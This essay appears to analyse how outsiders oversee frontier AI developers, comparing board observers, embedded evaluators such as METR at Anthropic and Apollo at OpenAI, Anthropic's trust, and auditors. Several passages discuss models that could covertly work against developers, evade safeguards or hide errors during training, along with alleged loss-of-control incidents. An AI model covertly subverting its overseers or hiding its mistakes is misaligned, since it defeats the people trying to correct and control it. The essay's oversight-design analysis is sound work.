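The observers have better ways to check what management tells them than most board observers do. Through the nonprofit, they can ask for access to employees, models and research. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside evaluators would begin working inside the company. Their findings could also help the SSC. But part-time members without staff can check only a few things.

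Checking also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former coworkers afraid to speak up. They also wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and top executives, so at least some direct contact existed before the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns, the SSC has reason to tell staff plainly that they can contact its members and which technical details they may share.

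The arrangement is strongest when the observers want to act, because Kolter can ask his committee to stop a risky release, whereas an ordinary observer could only argue against it. He would need a majority, however, and three of the five likely votes belong to PBC directors. If he and Christiano lost that vote, they could try to take their concern to an attorney general, but the published terms set no procedure for doing so. The memorandum provides for meetings with the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available for them. Adding the SSC's two observers to those meetings would give them a regular opportunity to raise their concerns with that office.

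## Access without a board seat

An outsider can learn how a developer handles risk without attending its board meetings. Some evaluators now work inside developers as embedded assessors, with access to certain internal systems and staff. Other outsiders, such as the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors, have power but less access. Comparing these arrangements with a limited seat helps show what the seat adds.

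### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

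Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

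A pilot at OpenAI that summer had shown how restrictive the terms of access can be. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to tell readers about the redactions.

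### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge a month after making it. *An update on independent evaluators*, which the company published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. The six-person team has company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

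Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. METR acts as a trusted intermediary that can read such material and publish its conclusions. It works from the company's own records, so it does not have to rely on a finished report.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

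Accounts differ on how far METR's access extends. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, says only that METR may have to leave them out of its publications. If METR can't read about a model's architecture, it has to take Anthropic's word on whether a new design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, which is one of the hardest safety questions.

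Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and only METR has the highest so far. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at the lowest level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Trusting a new evaluator with less at first is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes for more access also has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

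The size of METR's team is another limit. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that supervision of large banks relies on whole teams of inspectors, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expected a team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents, but he preferred the arrangement to having none.

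METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic when it found too little evidence in the company's February risk report. It concluded that an internal survey about how staff used Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research at an earlier stage than the report considered.

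In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and that some people in the field are calling for new regulation. A board observer bound by confidentiality could not have started that public debate.

### OpenAI's first phase

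OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and each has a different task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for good results.
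- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs during the later stages of training.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the assessors' access. This access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models and discussions with the researchers responsible, but each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs.

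The four differ in how independent they are of OpenAI's priorities. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, but he welcomed the extra help and called all four good choices.

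The programme's greatest strength is probably that all four will study models before or during training, or while only OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. An assessor who studied those responses would learn something about the developer's decisions as well as the model.

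### Apollo's terms

Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The materials include relevant code and datasets, training records with the available reasoning and rewards, and access to intermediate model versions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

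Apollo would find that last promise hard to check, because if a dataset is missing, it may be unable to tell whether OpenAI is protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo had argued that a truly independent evaluation requires the same access as an employee, including all useful data, logs and documentation, even when the developer would rather hide them.

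OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may prevent careless leaks, but it also gives a worried employee a good reason to stay quiet, especially a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports, one about training incentives and the other about tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

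OpenAI must also formally attest to findings from staff conversations before Apollo can publish them. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a model hid its errors during training and that the team changed its rewards. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it in writing, or if Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the training records. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

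There is a fair argument for this rule, since a remark over lunch can be wrong and an attestation gives the company a chance to correct the error. OpenAI would also face some consequences for refusing, because the refusal could become public. But the rule works least well for the information an overseer most needs from staff, such as a warning that managers dismissed without writing anything down.

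### Whether this is "employee-level" access

Several AI safety researchers objected that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She added that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

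Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such work is done. Mowshowitz also concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment, and noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked them to the White House accord on AI without mentioning the September pledge.

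OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

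The critics are right about the wording. An ordinary employee doesn't need approval for each colleague they talk to, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what both chief executives described. OpenAI's terms may still be enough for some narrower questions. For example, METR can probably learn a good deal about one training run from that run's records, without reading anybody's messages.

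Even with full employee-level access, outside overseers wouldn't learn everything the board discusses, because most employees don't. An engineer may know more than any director about a broken monitor but not know the launch date the company has promised its investors.

### Choosing the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets outsiders choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board.

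Trustees can fill the board with people who take safety seriously, which no observer or assessor can do, but trustees are less well placed to judge a particular model. Under the trust design Anthropic described in 2023, they had a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A merger would clearly qualify, but a failed safety test or a decision to shorten testing by two weeks probably would not.

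The trustees might hear about such things from the directors they chose, but those directors owe the company confidentiality. The directors may not know either, since Anthropic's prospectus apparently doesn't require release decisions to go to the board. The trustees' main remedy is to replace a director, which may change the company's decisions next year but is a poor way to stop a release that is days away.

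The trust might also not survive a serious conflict with investors. Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, which is sensible if the trustees turn out to be incompetent. But investors could also use it against trustees who were doing their job, and trustees who know this may avoid a confrontation. The protection the trust offers depends on how large the supermajority must be and how easily investors could assemble it.

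The trust could still be a good way to appoint a safety overseer. It could choose an AI safety expert as a full director, or ask Anthropic to admit an observer whom only the trustees could remove. Either would protect the overseer from management better than an ordinary contract would, and give the trustees someone at board meetings who could ask about test results.

### Auditors and the White House accord

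An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, applies this idea to the safety and security of advanced AI and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors verify the company's claims continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

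By that measure, Apollo's pilot ranks toward the bottom. OpenAI selects the staff and controls which records Apollo receives, so a dishonest developer could steer the assessment. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks stronger because METR can explore internal systems itself, but it still needs Anthropic's permission.

Audits have an advantage over more open-ended assessments because everybody knows beforehand what standard applies and what counts as a failure. If a company has promised to monitor every test of hacking ability, an auditor can count the tests that ran without monitoring. Where the company has set no standard, as with OpenAI's missing safeguards for Critical models, the auditor has less to measure against.

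Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a similar commitment when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic describes the external auditor commitment as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so a company may be able to meet it with either.

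The accord does not explain how to conduct the independent reviews. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by the companies. Without such rules, a signatory could hire a reviewer for a narrow task, restrict what the reviewer publishes and still claim to have kept its promise.

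The reviews could be more useful if the auditor reported directly to a board committee. But an overseer with no right to attend committee meetings might then never hear the findings.

### What each route misses

The table compares these routes on the four parts of the test for meaningful information. The board observer in the table hears strategy discussions and receives all the directors' papers, but has no extra rights to talk to staff. The entries are judgements based on the terms described above.

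| | Complete? | Early enough? | Can they check it? | Can they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Strong on technical evidence, weak on board decisions | Usually, since the team works inside the company | Yes, from internal records and staff | Can publish, but has no published power to stop a release |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covers four claims about subversion | Only for the agreed models and periods | Partly, with materials and staff that OpenAI approves | Can publish conclusions, though OpenAI may redact the evidence |
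| Anthropic's trustees | Weak on individual models | Rarely, for a single release | Mostly through the directors they choose | Can change the board |
| Auditor | Covers whatever the standard covers | Depends on how often audits happen | Yes, if access is deep | Can report a failure |
| Board observer | Strong on decisions and commercial reasons | Before board decisions, but perhaps after executives have decided | Hardly at all | Can argue with the directors |

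Suppose a company plans 20 days of safety tests, and its board then promises investors an earlier launch. An assessor sees from the logs that testing stopped after nine days but may not know why. An observer hears about the promise, and then hears an executive say that testing is "on track". The assessor might report a scheduling mistake, and the observer, who hasn't seen the logs, might report nothing.

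Assessors and board observers can learn some of the same things. METR's team has tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, so it may well see advice that goes to executives, and an observer can learn technical facts from a good board paper. But an assessor has no obvious way to hear directors weigh a risk against revenue, and an observer cannot discover that a test log is incomplete.

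### Assessors who report to the overseer

A developer could have embedded assessors report to an overseer with a limited board seat. The overseer would know which decisions were coming and the commercial pressure behind them, and the assessors would check the technical facts.

It might work like this:

1. The overseer hears at a board meeting that the company has brought a launch forward.
2. The overseer asks the assessors which safety tests have become shorter or disappeared since the last meeting.
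3. The assessors examine the logs, talk to staff and send the same unedited report to management and the overseer.
4. Management has a few days to correct errors in a written reply, which the overseer reads alongside the original.
5. The overseer takes the findings to the board before it approves the launch.

The overseer doesn't have to tell the assessors the new launch date. This matters because assessors may work with rival developers, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. A question about shortened tests lets the assessors find the problem without carrying one developer's plans to another.

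Confidentiality is also easier to handle than with a public report. OpenAI's concern about secrets can justify keeping Apollo's evidence from the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep it from somebody who already attends board meetings and has promised confidentiality. METR's assessment of four developers earlier in 2026 is a partial precedent. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. A contract could let the overseer read the private report too. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, such an overseer would have received all 61 pages.

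The report should reach the overseer before management can edit it. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers involved said the main conclusions remained, but tone and emphasis can determine whether a busy director treats a finding as urgent.

Assessors would also give a part-time overseer much more working time. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If each incident took two days to examine, an overseer working one day a week would need about three years to examine them all. Six assessors could do it in a little over five weeks, or just under a third of a four-month posting. They could then bring the overseer the few incidents that needed a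 board decision.

TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including those at Apollo, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Having both an assessor and an overseer might have helped. An assessor who saw the 27 June alert might have disagreed with the staff who let the evaluation continue, and might have told the overseer. The overseer would then have had two weeks to press for a pause. But the assessor might equally have misread the signs, as OpenAI's staff did. An assessor with a narrow assignment, such as one training run, might never have seen the alert.

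The scope of the assessors' work is therefore as important as their ability to report to the board. The overseer should be able to widen that scope when something unexpected appears, and management should need the overseer's agreement to narrow it or end the assessors' contract early. The overseer should also have a say in choosing the assessors. Reuters reports that experts worry about the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them.

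Employees may be more guarded if they think the board will hear everything they tell an assessor. An engineer who admits a mistake to a visiting researcher might not want the chief executive to hear about it. Assessors could leave out names unless the person agreed to be identified, and promise to report safety problems rather than ordinary errors. Anonymity is difficult in small teams, though, since everyone may know who ran a particular test.

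Private reporting could also replace publication. A developer could tell the public that its assessors now report to the board, then use this to justify publishing less. If the directors then ignored a warning, nobody outside the company would know. Assessors should keep a separate right to publish and be able to dispute redactions. The overseer, who would have read the full and redacted versions, could help settle those disputes but should not be able to block a report.

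The overseer's main danger is relying too heavily on one group of assessors. If METR misses a problem, an overseer who reads only METR's work will miss it too. Occasional direct conversations with safety staff or giving a sample of the work to a different evaluator would provide another check.

This arrangement still gives nobody the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the assessors could report to the SSC, which already has that power. At a developer without such a committee, the overseer would need the right to delay a decision until the board had considered the assessors' findings. The signatories of the White House accord have already promised an outside review and a board committee, so most of the extra work would be specifying who reports to whom, how quickly, and which decisions must wait for a response.
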